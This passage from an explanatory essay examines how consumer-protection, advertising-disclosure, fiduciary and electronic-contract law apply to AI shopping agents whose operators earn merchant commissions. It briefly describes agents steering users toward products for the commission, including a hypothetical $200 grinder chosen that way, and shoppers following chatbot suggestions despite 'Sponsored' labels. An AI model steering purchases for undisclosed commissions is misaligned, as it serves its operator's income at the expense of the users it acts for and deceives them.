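Consumer law already covers many of the ways an operator might earn money from its recommendations. The EU's list of practices that are always unfair includes showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. According to the 2019 law that added this entry, a higher commission counts as such a payment if it leads to a higher ranking. A flat 4% commission from every merchant therefore wouldn't need to be disclosed under this rule, but an 8% commission that got a merchant onto the shortlist would. It is less clear what an operator has to disclose when its agent buys something without showing a list.

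The US FTC's guides on endorsements call for clear disclosure of any connection between a seller and whoever recommends its product, if buyers would not expect the connection and it could affect how much they trust the recommendation. The guides predate AI agents, but their principle fits a commission well. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority issued guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers. It told them that they are responsible for what an agent says and does, just as they are for their staff, even if another company supplied the agent.

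These rules limit income from placement more than income from commissions that are the same for every merchant. Their effect on placement income depends on whether shoppers act on disclosures. In the e-book experiment, most shoppers who saw the "Sponsored" labels still followed the chatbot's suggestion.

None of these rules requires an agent to choose what is best for its user. Lawyers and some financial advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which forbids secret commissions, but courts don't apply it to everyone who gives advice. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled on car dealers who had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed no duty of loyalty, because customers could see that the dealers were there to sell cars. One borrower still won under a law on unfair credit, partly because the commission made up 55% of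 the total cost of his loan and he had not been told about it.

An AI agent's operator is in some ways closer to an adviser than to a car dealer, because it isn't selling the goods itself and it invites people to let it decide for them. A company that advertises an agent as acting for its user might find it harder to argue that it was only looking after its own interests. But an operator could write terms stating that it earns commissions and has no duty to act in users' interests, and most users would accept them without reading them.

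Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a contract can be binding even if software made it and no person reviewed it. A user may therefore owe the merchant $200 for a grinder that the agent chose for its commission. Whether the user can recover any overpayment from the operator depends on what duty the operator owes the user, which courts have not yet defined. Until they do, people have a reason to keep approving purchases themselves.
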